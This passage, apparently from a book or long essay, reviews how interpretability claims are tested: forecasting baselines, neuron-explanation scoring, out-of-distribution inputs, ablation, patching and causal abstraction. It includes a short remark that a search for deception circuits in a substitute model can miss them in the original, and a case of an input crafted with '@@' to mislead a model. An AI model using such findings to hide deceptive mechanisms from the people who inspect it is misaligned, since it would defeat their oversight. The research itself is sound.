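The AIMS contest used the Brier score, a common way to score forecasts. The forecaster gives a probability *p* that the model will show some behaviour, such as accepting a string. The outcome *o* is 1 if the model does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

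Suppose a model shows the behaviour on seven of ten inputs. A forecaster who knows only that the behaviour occurs about 70 per cent of the time gives a probability of 0.7 for every input. She is off by 0.3 on seven inputs and by 0.7 on three, so her score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A second forecaster, who has studied the internals, gives 0.9 for the seven inputs and 0.1 for the other three. She is off by 0.1 every time, so she scores 0.01, a gain of 0.20 over the baseline.

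Both forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If the first thinks the behaviour is 70 per cent likely, her expected score for saying *p* is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. If she said 1.0 every time to sound more certain, her expected score would be 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 anybody can get by always saying 0.5.

A weak baseline makes the gain look large. Suppose another person who had only watched the model noticed that the exceptions were mostly long inputs, and forecast 0.8 for the seven and 0.2 for the three. She would score 0.04, and the gain from studying the internals would shrink from 0.20 to 0.03. A fair comparison gives both forecasters the same examples of the model's behaviour and lets the baseline forecaster use them as well as she can.

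A gain is also easier to interpret if we know how large it could have been. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that when researchers don't specify the task properly, nobody can tell whether a poor result means the method failed or the task was too easy or too hard. Mayne and colleagues deal with part of this problem by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible. If forecasters are right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation and 85 per cent with it, they have gained 5 points out of a possible 20, so the explanation has removed a quarter of their errors.

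A clever reader may also supply information that an explanation lacks. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoid this by replacing the reader with a fixed calculation. It adds up the effects that the explanation assigns to each fact about the input and compares the total with the model's output on new data. A more flexible reader, such as another trained model, could fill gaps in the explanation with patterns it had learned. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the calculation shows what information an explanation contains, not whether a person could understand it. It also works only for explanations that assign numerical effects, which rules out most descriptions of circuits.

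### Whether looking inside improves the forecasts

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured this gain on 720 small language models. They trained each one to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a list of ten facts. A hidden rule based on one to four of these facts determined the right answer. The forecaster was a pair of larger language models. The pair received ten inputs with the small model's answers and, in some conditions, the output of one interpretability tool. One model worked out a rule from this evidence, and the other applied it to predict the small model's decisions on 90 more inputs.

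A person can also learn about a model by asking it to explain itself, which requires no access to its internals. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to state their true rule, some to state a false one, and some to give no explanation.

| What the forecaster saw | Models trained to give no explanation | Models that stated the true rule | Models that stated a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
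| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The percentages are the share of predictions that were correct, give or take about two points. Relevance patching estimates how strongly each part of the input affects the answer by tracing the effect back through the network. It helped in all three groups, though asking the models worked at least as well when they stated their true rule. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Neither these features nor circuit tracing, which maps how features influence each other, reliably helped.

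This result is discouraging for anyone whose claim to understand a model rests on a circuit diagram. The models were small and followed artificial rules, and a human expert might have used the tools better than the language models did. But the rules were also much simpler than most of what a chatbot does. Even the successful tool mainly helped the forecaster identify which facts mattered, and a person can know that without knowing how the network combines them.

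The gain also depended on how many examples of behaviour the forecaster had seen. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points when the models gave no explanation or a false one. The difference narrowed as the number of examples grew. A researcher who reports a gain should therefore say how many examples the baseline forecaster had.

Ordinary language models don't come with labels marking their explanations as true or false. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 of them on 7,000 pairs of questions on topics including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The models' explanations of their own answers removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the forecasters' errors, but between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four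 women, and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit on a different set of cases. Five forecasting models did no better with two language models' explanations than without them. After researchers trained the two language models to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker forecasters but misled the stronger ones. A model's account of itself may still belong in the baseline, because anyone can ask for it. If a researcher predicts no better than someone who asked the model, studying its internals has not improved her predictions.

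### Predicting a neuron from a description

Researchers also test explanations of single parts of a model, such as a neuron, by using them to predict that part's activity instead of the model's output. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activations, and it wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only this description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. They scored the description by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Human contractors also wrote and scored explanations for comparison.

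They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the great majority scored poorly, and human explanations were better than GPT-4's. OpenAI cautions in its summary that the explanations describe only which text activates a neuron, not what the neuron does to the rest of the network. Because they describe only a correlation, they may fail on unusual text.

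Even the high scores were misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences that should activate each neuron according to its explanation, and the neuron was active in 64 per cent of them. Of the text they collected that did activate the neuron, only half fitted the explanation. The explanations did contain some information, since explanations paired with random neurons predicted nothing. But within this group, explanations with higher original scores were no more accurate.

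Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can score well. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but be given the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten passages, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Few random passages contain "2001", so the mistake would almost never show up. To find the mistake, someone has to read the explanation and write a sentence that could prove it wrong.

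Later work replaced neurons with the features that sparse autoencoders find. Because there are so many of these features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced tests that need less compute. In one test, called fuzzing, a language model receives a passage with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the feature's explanation.

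High scores on such tests turned out to be easy to get. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from networks with random weights can score surprisingly close to features from trained ones. An explanation of a random network's feature may be accurate, for instance if the feature responds to a particular word, but it doesn't describe anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. Its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

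The scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with different texts, random samples, explaining models and wordings. For one small model, the random choice of passages accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores on the test Bills and colleagues used, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7 per cent. The ten best-explained features in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another.

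*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested how well a simple rule could do on fuzzing without seeing the explanation. The software that builds the test usually marks more tokens in passages where the feature is inactive. A rule that counted the marks, and used the number the software gives to inactive passages, was right 96.9 per cent of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages. Language models that read the explanations scored 83.8 per cent. On 500 new features, a rule that did not use that number scored 90.2 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for the language models. A similar comparison on a second model was inconclusive.

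The explanations still have some value. When Chen removed the clues and used ordinary text, one scoring model's guesses correlated with the real activations at 0.331 if it read the right explanation and at 0.013 if it read another feature's explanation. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get without the explanation. This is the same precaution as comparing a researcher who has studied the internals with someone who has only watched the model's behavior.

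### The case for asking only for prediction

If outsiders can predict a model well, understanding its internals may seem unnecessary. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a 2026 position paper, argues that people hold AI to a standard they apply to nothing else of similar complexity. Employers give people dangerous jobs based on how they behave, without scanning their brains. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully knowing how these drugs work. The paper attributes the demand for mechanistic understanding to a belief that humans are exceptional, and cites similarities between brains and language models as a reason to judge both the same way.

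Some philosophers object that scientists can publish everything others need to judge a conclusion, whereas the workings of an AI system used in science are hidden. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists can't publish an accurate account of everything that went on in their heads either. If other scientists can judge the conclusion without such an account, hidden workings alone are no reason to distrust the AI system.

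The position paper proposes a Predictive Understanding Benchmark open to any method, whether or not it uses the model's internals. Methods would give probabilities, scored by measures such as the Brier score, at four levels of increasing difficulty. The hardest test would be whether a method developed on one model also works on another. This has an advantage over asking researchers whether they understand the model, because a method with an elegant theory but poor forecasts would lose to better forecasters, and the scores would show by how much.

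In a pilot with Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model from Google, the paper compared forecasts based on the model's behaviour with those of a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations. On unfamiliar questions the behavioural forecasts scored 0.104 and the probe 0.501, where lower is better. The paper describes the probe's result as chance, but it is worse, since always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25. To score 0.5, a forecaster has to be confidently wrong about half the time. The behavioural score is hard to judge without knowing how often the predicted outcome occurred. If it occurred in 12 per cent of cases, always forecasting 0.12 would score about the same.

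One pilot on one small model can't show that behaviour is generally the better guide. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used probes to predict whether six larger models would answer questions correctly. The probes did slightly worse on familiar kinds of trivia than forecasters trained on the models' past results and given only the question text, but better on most of the new kinds of question. A benchmark open to both approaches would help show when each one works.

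The comparison with medicine is persuasive about when people may rely on something. A software firm that has accurately forecast a model's mistakes for a year has good reason to keep using it for the same work, much as a doctor has good reason to prescribe lithium. But the doctor doesn't claim to know how lithium works, and the firm's forecasts don't entitle its engineer to claim to know how the model works. One can accept the whole argument about double standards and still ask anyone who claims to know this for further evidence.

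### A table that predicts everything

There are 2,097,150 possible strings of between one and twenty brackets. Suppose a colleague runs the bracket classifier on all of them, records the answers in a table and gives it to an engineer who has never looked at the network. She can answer every forward or counterfactual question about these strings correctly, with a Brier score of 0. But she can't say why the network accepts `())(` or which of its parts are involved.

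A defender of prediction could object that the table only works if somebody has already run the network on every test input. Nobody could make one for a large language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. Anyone who predicts such a model's answers to new questions must therefore have found some pattern in its behaviour, which sounds a lot like understanding.

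In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) join other philosophers in seeing understanding as a mental model, and add that a person who can predict something from that model doesn't need to store it separately. The astronomer Johannes Kepler, for example, turned Tycho Brahe's long records of the planets into three short laws. Rewriting the records in shorthand would also have shortened them, but it would have taught nobody anything new about the planets.

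The engineer with the table is in the stenographer's position. If she studied the table, she might notice that the network accepts a string exactly when it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. That one-line rule would replace two million entries, and she would understand the network's behaviour much better. The rule would be like Kepler's laws, which describe how the planets move without mentioning gravity. She would have learned it from the answers alone, and it would fit a network that keeps a running balance as well as one that compares two tallies.

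The table is also a problem for an engineer who does understand the internals. If the baseline forecaster has the table, her predictions can't be better than his, even if she has correctly traced every circuit. She can only show what she knows by answering questions the table doesn't cover, such as what the network will do with a string of 22 brackets, or with `())(` after somebody has changed one of the network's weights.

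## Success on unfamiliar inputs

A string of 22 brackets is not in the engineer's table, but it can still be a poor test of what she understands. If it has eleven opening brackets followed by eleven closing ones, the counting rule and the nesting rule both accept it, so she will be right whichever rule she believes. The much shorter string `())(` is a better test because the two rules give different answers for it.

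Suppose she considers the two rules equally likely and knows that such networks obey their rule 99 per cent of the time. When the rules agree on a string, a correct answer is equally probable under both, so after a million such answers her confidence in the nesting rule is still 50 per cent. If the network then rejects `())(`, on which the rules disagree, her confidence rises to 99 per cent.

Inputs are in-distribution if they resemble the model's training data, or the data used to form an explanation, and out-of-distribution if they do not. *Position* (2026), a paper on using the training process in interpretability, warns that checking an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. An explanation that describes a real mechanism should also predict the model's behaviour on inputs where that mechanism still works but rival shortcuts fail.

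### A rule that nobody had proposed

Li and colleagues gave this kind of test to their 270 bracket classifiers, which were small transformers with one, two or three layers. Some were trained with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. All 270 got at least 99 per cent of familiar strings right. Each then received 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string, only 3 rejected every string, and 201 accepted some and rejected others, so saying that a network "checks nesting" is usually an approximation. No single-layer network learned the nesting rule.

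Eighteen networks accepted an unfamiliar string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, where it would have been right only about 75 per cent of the time. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early in training, and that these networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

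| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())(` | yes | no | yes |
| `)(()` | yes | no | no |

An engineer who thought one of these 18 networks counts brackets would correctly predict its answer to `())(` and might stop testing. She would need a string like `)(()` to discover her mistake.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues also tried to predict which rule a network would follow from its internals on familiar strings alone. They examined its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let it draw on earlier symbols. A head gives each symbol so far a weight, and the weights add up to one. The network produces its output at a marker after the last bracket, so they recorded how each head divided its attention there.

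They call a position in a string a violation if the running balance there is below zero. In `()))` the balance goes 1, 0, −1, −2, so the last two positions are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if its weights on the violations are all above some threshold and its weights on the other positions are all below it, or the reverse. For example, a head that gave these four brackets weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would track violations. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

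Li and colleagues expected a network with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But 32 per cent of all the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, so the absence of a head is much weaker evidence of how a network will treat these strings than its presence.

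They compared this forecast with two others. One used only each network's depth, number of heads and weight decay, and the other used 15 numbers summarising the network's attention. For unseen networks, the table gives each forecast's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random nesting network above a random non-nesting one.

| Basis of the forecast | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with unfamiliar training settings |
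|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When Li and colleagues trained networks with familiar settings, predictions based on those settings alone were more accurate than predictions based on the networks' internals. When the combination of depth and weight decay was new, predictions from the settings were little better than guessing, but the internals remained useful. So a researcher has a better chance of showing that she has learned something from a model's internals when past experience with similar models is no guide.

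Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" They give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

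They looked for heads that attend strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had one, and 76 per cent of those followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The forecast from heads was right for 57 models, only slightly better than always guessing the main-clause rule, which the published figures imply would be right for about 53. A head that merely attends to the first auxiliary would also pass this test, because the main auxiliary comes first in every familiar sentence.

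### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether a hierarchical head is the part of the network that applies the nesting rule, Li and colleagues ablated attention by forcing every head to spread it evenly. The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends with a balance below zero, and otherwise attend more to the other positions.

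After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the unfamiliar strings, as expected if these heads help apply the nesting rule. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of them. Either type of head was a good predictor that a network would follow the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads had made networks less likely to follow it. An engineer who saw a sign-matching head could therefore correctly predict that the network would reject `())(` but wrongly conclude that the head helped cause the rejection.

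The reversal appeared only when Li and colleagues sorted the heads by what they did on unfamiliar strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the forecasts, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. In the question-forming models, ablating the heads that predicted the rule made almost no difference.

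The ablations also showed that tests on familiar inputs can reveal little about a part's role. Flattening all the attention in the bracket classifiers reduced their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but substantially changed their answers to unfamiliar strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An engineer who ablated a head and saw no change on familiar strings could easily be wrong to conclude that the head did nothing.

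### Does a useful explanation have to be true?

Li and colleagues defend their forecasts with instrumentalism, the view that science aims to predict what people can observe and need not describe what is really there. They compare their work to genetics, where researchers used correlations to link red hair to painkiller tolerance. They argue that causal experiments also have problems, because cutting out one part of a complicated system can disturb others, and several accounts may fit the result. They aim to give AI models something like the tolerances of an engineered instrument, so that users know where a model may fail.

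A realist thinks that a good explanation describes things that exist and do what it says they do. She can accept that the forecasts succeeded and attribute their success to the part of the explanation that was true. Networks with hierarchical heads do track where the balance drops below zero. The mistake was to assume that every such head uses this information to reject strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

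The realist can also point out that a correlation is reliable only while whatever produced it stays the same. The AUROC of the forecast from hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings. An engineer who wanted to make a network stricter about nesting might strengthen a sign-matching head and make the network less strict.

Some evidence suggests that predictions of a model's behavior hold up better on unfamiliar inputs when they are based on the causes of that behavior. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether language models would answer correctly on five tasks. One task was to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found activations that carry intermediate results of this calculation. Huang, Tao and colleagues copied these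 activations from a new question into the model's runs on questions it had already answered correctly, and checked whether the model then gave its answer to the new question.

Huang, Tao and colleagues judged a model's answers using activations chosen for what they cause. They made questions unfamiliar by, for example, replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. On such questions, their method raised the average AUROC by about 14 per cent over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or activations chosen without regard to what they cause. On familiar questions, methods based on causes only matched or slightly outperformed the model's confidence. The researchers also had to run the model on each new question to obtain the activations, so they were judging its answers rather than forecasting them from an explanation alone.

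An instrumentalist can welcome this result, since she is willing to use causes if they improve her predictions. But Li and colleagues' forecasts support only the claim that networks with this kind of head usually check nesting.

### Explanations that fitted only one dataset

Researchers had already found that explanations of language models can fail on new data. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model then in wide use. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters handling things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

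Someone who used only one of these collections could have reported a clear but wrong meaning for the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, but also in 82 per cent of the sets for random combinations of neurons. They both saw one in only 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

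They attribute this mainly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, and each collection covers a different region of activation space. The annotators' imagination also contributed, since one found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 in 25. Still, the neurons carried some meaning. For a few pairs of a neuron and a word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased, in all four collections.

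*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with simplified copies of models. Researchers often discard most of the detail in a model's activations and study what remains. Friedman and colleagues did this with small transformers trained to complete strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the numbers that determine where the model attends, then used the simplified copy to make predictions.

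A copy that kept only four dimensions of these numbers agreed with the original almost perfectly on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original still did almost perfectly, but the copy often went wrong. Another copy, which kept only the symbol that received the most attention, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. A researcher who relied on these copies would have underestimated the model in the first case and overestimated it in the second.

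Friedman and colleagues suggest that the copies kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer ones that the model needed for unfamiliar strings. Fitting the copies to more varied data might help, but a feature that accounts for little of the variation in the activations can still matter a great deal for unusual inputs.

The same worry applies to the sparse autoencoders that researchers now use to find features, because these tools also replace part of a model with a more readable substitute. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers search the substitute for circuits that produce deception and find none, the original model may still have one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, offers some encouraging evidence. It found that features from an autoencoder trained only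 on text also responded to images of the same things, though it calls these observations very preliminary.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that circuits can also depend on the examples used to find them. They made several variants of four simple tasks and searched for a circuit on each variant. To test a circuit, they ablated the rest of the model and measured how much of the original behaviour remained. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that both worked on the other variant's examples. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in seven neither did.

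One task gives the model a list of items in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. In Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found using questions about the first item scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, although to a person these are obviously the same task. Changes of wording or content don't always cause such a drop. Circuits for completing repeated sequences, for example, transferred in all nine pairs.

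A circuit with a good score can combine two separate mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed sums with questions about boxes, the search returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Most of the combined circuit's connections came from the circuits found on each task separately. A researcher who saw only the combined circuit might have concluded that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

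### An input designed to mislead the model

An explanation of a model is more impressive if it leads researchers to a mistake by the model that nobody would otherwise have expected. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. According to the paper, when the model continues text with lines of a fixed width, it keeps a running count of the characters in the current line, compares this with the width of earlier lines and breaks the line if the next word won't fit. Some of the attention heads involved attend from the end of one line to the end of the previous one.

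To find a way to mislead the model, Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads in a wider range of text. In listings of code changes, the heads sometimes attend to the symbols `@@`, which mark the start of a section. This suggested that `@@` might also distract them in ordinary prose, so the researchers inserted the symbols into a passage about choosing a metal, keeping the line the same length. Before the change, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79, because "aluminum" would not fit on the line. With `@@` in the passage, the heads also attended to the symbols, and the model no longer correctly predicted the line break.

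Any odd pair of characters might have disrupted the model's prediction, so Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 of them in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and the line break remained the most likely continuation. The few that greatly disrupted the prediction were mostly pairs used in code or as separators, and pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to be more disruptive. The trick also worked when they asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

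Someone with no access to the internals could have found `@@` by trying enough pairs, but they would have had to suspect that stray symbols affect line breaks, and they would not have known why some pairs matter. The attention patterns gave Gurnee and colleagues a specific guess and a reason for it. They got the guess by watching the same heads in other kinds of text, not from line-breaking text alone. One success can't show how often such guesses are right.

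### How unfamiliar an input must be, and who should choose it

An input can be new to a model without differing from its training data in a way that matters. Philosophers distinguish between predicting a fact and accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit a known fact. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply this distinction to the outputs of AI models. They trained a network to recognise cancer in tissue images from one Dutch hospital. Its AUROC was 0.98 on new slides from that hospital and 0.94 on slides from another hospital, which prepared and stained its samples differently.

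Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the network's correct answers on new slides are not automatically predictions in the philosophers' sense. If the slides share the patterns that training selected the network for, its success is closer to accommodation. The same problem applies to explanations of a network. If an engineer watches a network sort thousands of strings and concludes that it counts brackets, another string of the same kind adds almost no evidence for that conclusion, even if nobody has written that string before.

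An input is useful if the claim covers it and a plausible rival claim gives a different answer on it, however strange or ordinary it looks. `())(` looks ordinary, but the two rules give different answers on it. A string of 60 brackets is much stranger, but it can't test any claim about Li and colleagues' networks, which take at most 40.

It is hard to know in advance which changes to the inputs will matter. Friedman and colleagues also simplified models trained on Java code. The simplified copies matched the originals less well on other programming languages. But they matched just as well on Java with deeper nesting than in training, even though deeper nesting had worsened the match on the bracket strings. A researcher should therefore test several kinds of change before claiming that an explanation holds on unfamiliar inputs.

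The researcher should also let someone else choose at least some of the unfamiliar inputs. She knows where her explanation works best and may pick those inputs without meaning to. A colleague who believes a rival explanation has a strong reason to look for inputs on which she is wrong.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which entrants' software receives an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of alteration, and must predict whether the model will still succeed on most versions altered in that way. The organisers wrote the solutions as short programs so that they could alter a problem and calculate the new answer. They keep the 30 test problems secret. In an early trial with one model, a simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 58 per cent of the time, and one based on signs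 of uncertainty in the model's reasoning was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The contest prevents entrants from choosing convenient problems, but the rules let them use a model's output probabilities and other outside signals. A program could therefore win without any account of the mechanism. Štefánik and colleagues also leave out cases where the alterations have no consistent effect, which makes the task easier than judging a model in use.

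A rival can only choose inputs that test the explanations he has thought of. Suppose one engineer thinks the network counts brackets, another thinks it tracks nesting, and both choose `())(` as the test. If the network uses the first-symbol shortcut, it will accept the string, and the engineer who believes in counting will seem to be right. A random sample of strings with equal counts would soon have included some that begin with a closing bracket, which the network would have rejected. The tester should therefore use random inputs from the whole range the claim covers, as well as inputs on which the known explanations disagree.

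## Changing the internals and predicting the result

Testing a bracket classifier on more strings cannot settle some disagreements about how it works. Suppose one engineer thinks the network keeps a running balance, and another thinks it counts opening and closing brackets separately and compares the two counts at the end. Both accounts predict the same answer for every string, but they predict different results if someone changes a number inside the network while it is running. If the network keeps a separate count of closing brackets, raising that count from 2 to 3 on `(())` should change the answer to no, and then raising the count of opening brackets to 3 should change it back to yes. A network with only a running balance has no two numbers that work like this.

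Ylikoski holds that understanding rests on knowing what depends on what. If so, an explanation of a network implies what will happen if someone changes part of it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt a similar view of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward.

Many researchers treat intervention as the strongest test of an explanation. It can also reveal parts of a model that predict a behaviour without producing it. In Li and colleagues' networks, for example, some attention heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule but made it less likely to do so.

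### Ablation, patching and steering

To ablate a part of a network, a researcher replaces its activation with a neutral value, such as zero, during a run, lets the later layers calculate from there, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run on the same input. In the hand-made nesting network, the third of the neurons that detect early closing brackets is active on `())(`, so the network rejects the string. An engineer can predict that setting this activation to zero will make the network accept the string, because the final balance is 0 and no other such neuron is active. She can also predict that the same ablation won't change the answer to `(()`, because the final balance there is 1.

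Patching takes the replacement value from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe it with a language model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activation with the stored one.
3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

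If it does, the part matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Researchers can also patch along a direction, which is a pattern of weights across many neurons. The weighted sum of the neurons' activations measures how far the activations lie along the direction. The patch changes the activations only along the direction, so that the sum matches its value in the other run.

In steering, the researcher picks a direction, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the model's activations. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a direction reliably makes a model more likely to refuse requests, and the effect varies with the strength.

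### Copying an intermediate result

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher believes that one part of it holds the intermediate sum *S* = *a* + *b*. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where *S* should be 3 and the output is 6. She then runs it on (4, 5, 6), where *S* should be 9 and the output is 15. If she is right and she copies that part's activation from the second run into the first, the network should add 9 to the first run's *c*, which is 3, and output 12.

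Researchers often call this kind of patching an interchange intervention when they have an algorithm to compare with the network. Neither input has 12 as its ordinary answer, so the result would be hard to explain if the part did nothing. But the hypothesis that the part holds *b* + *c* also predicts 12, because the copied value would be 11 and the network would add the remaining 1. The researcher can separate the two hypotheses by replacing (4, 5, 6) with (4, 5, 9).

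| What the part holds | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) | Output after copying from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* only | 9 | 9 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

One pair of inputs is not enough, so the researcher repeats the swap on many pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the one her algorithm predicts. If 850 of 1,000 swaps come out as predicted, the accuracy is 85 per cent. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that an algorithm scoring 100 per cent faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions tested. The score does not measure how well the algorithm predicts the results of other swaps.

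The score also needs a baseline. On a yes-or-no task, guessing gets half the swaps right. If the algorithm predicts that many swaps will leave the answer unchanged, even a part of the model that does nothing will score well on those swaps.

### When an algorithm describes a network

Interchange interventions test whether an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network. Suppose a mapping translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. A researcher can change the activations, run the network and translate the result, or she can translate the change first, make it in the algorithm and run that. If both routes always give the same result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction, which means it leaves out most of the network's detail but gets the causes and effects right.

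Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In a network built by hand for this task, one neuron computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. Both neurons are at zero exactly when the inputs match, so together they correspond to the algorithm's variable "the first pair matches", though neither does alone.

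Training rarely produces such a convenient grouping. In a network trained on this task, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but they could match them to directions. They used distributed alignment search, which gradually adjusts the directions until swaps along them give the outputs the algorithm predicts. Because the search selects directions that pass the test, a researcher has to check them afterwards on pairs of inputs the search never used.

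### Changing behaviour without knowing why

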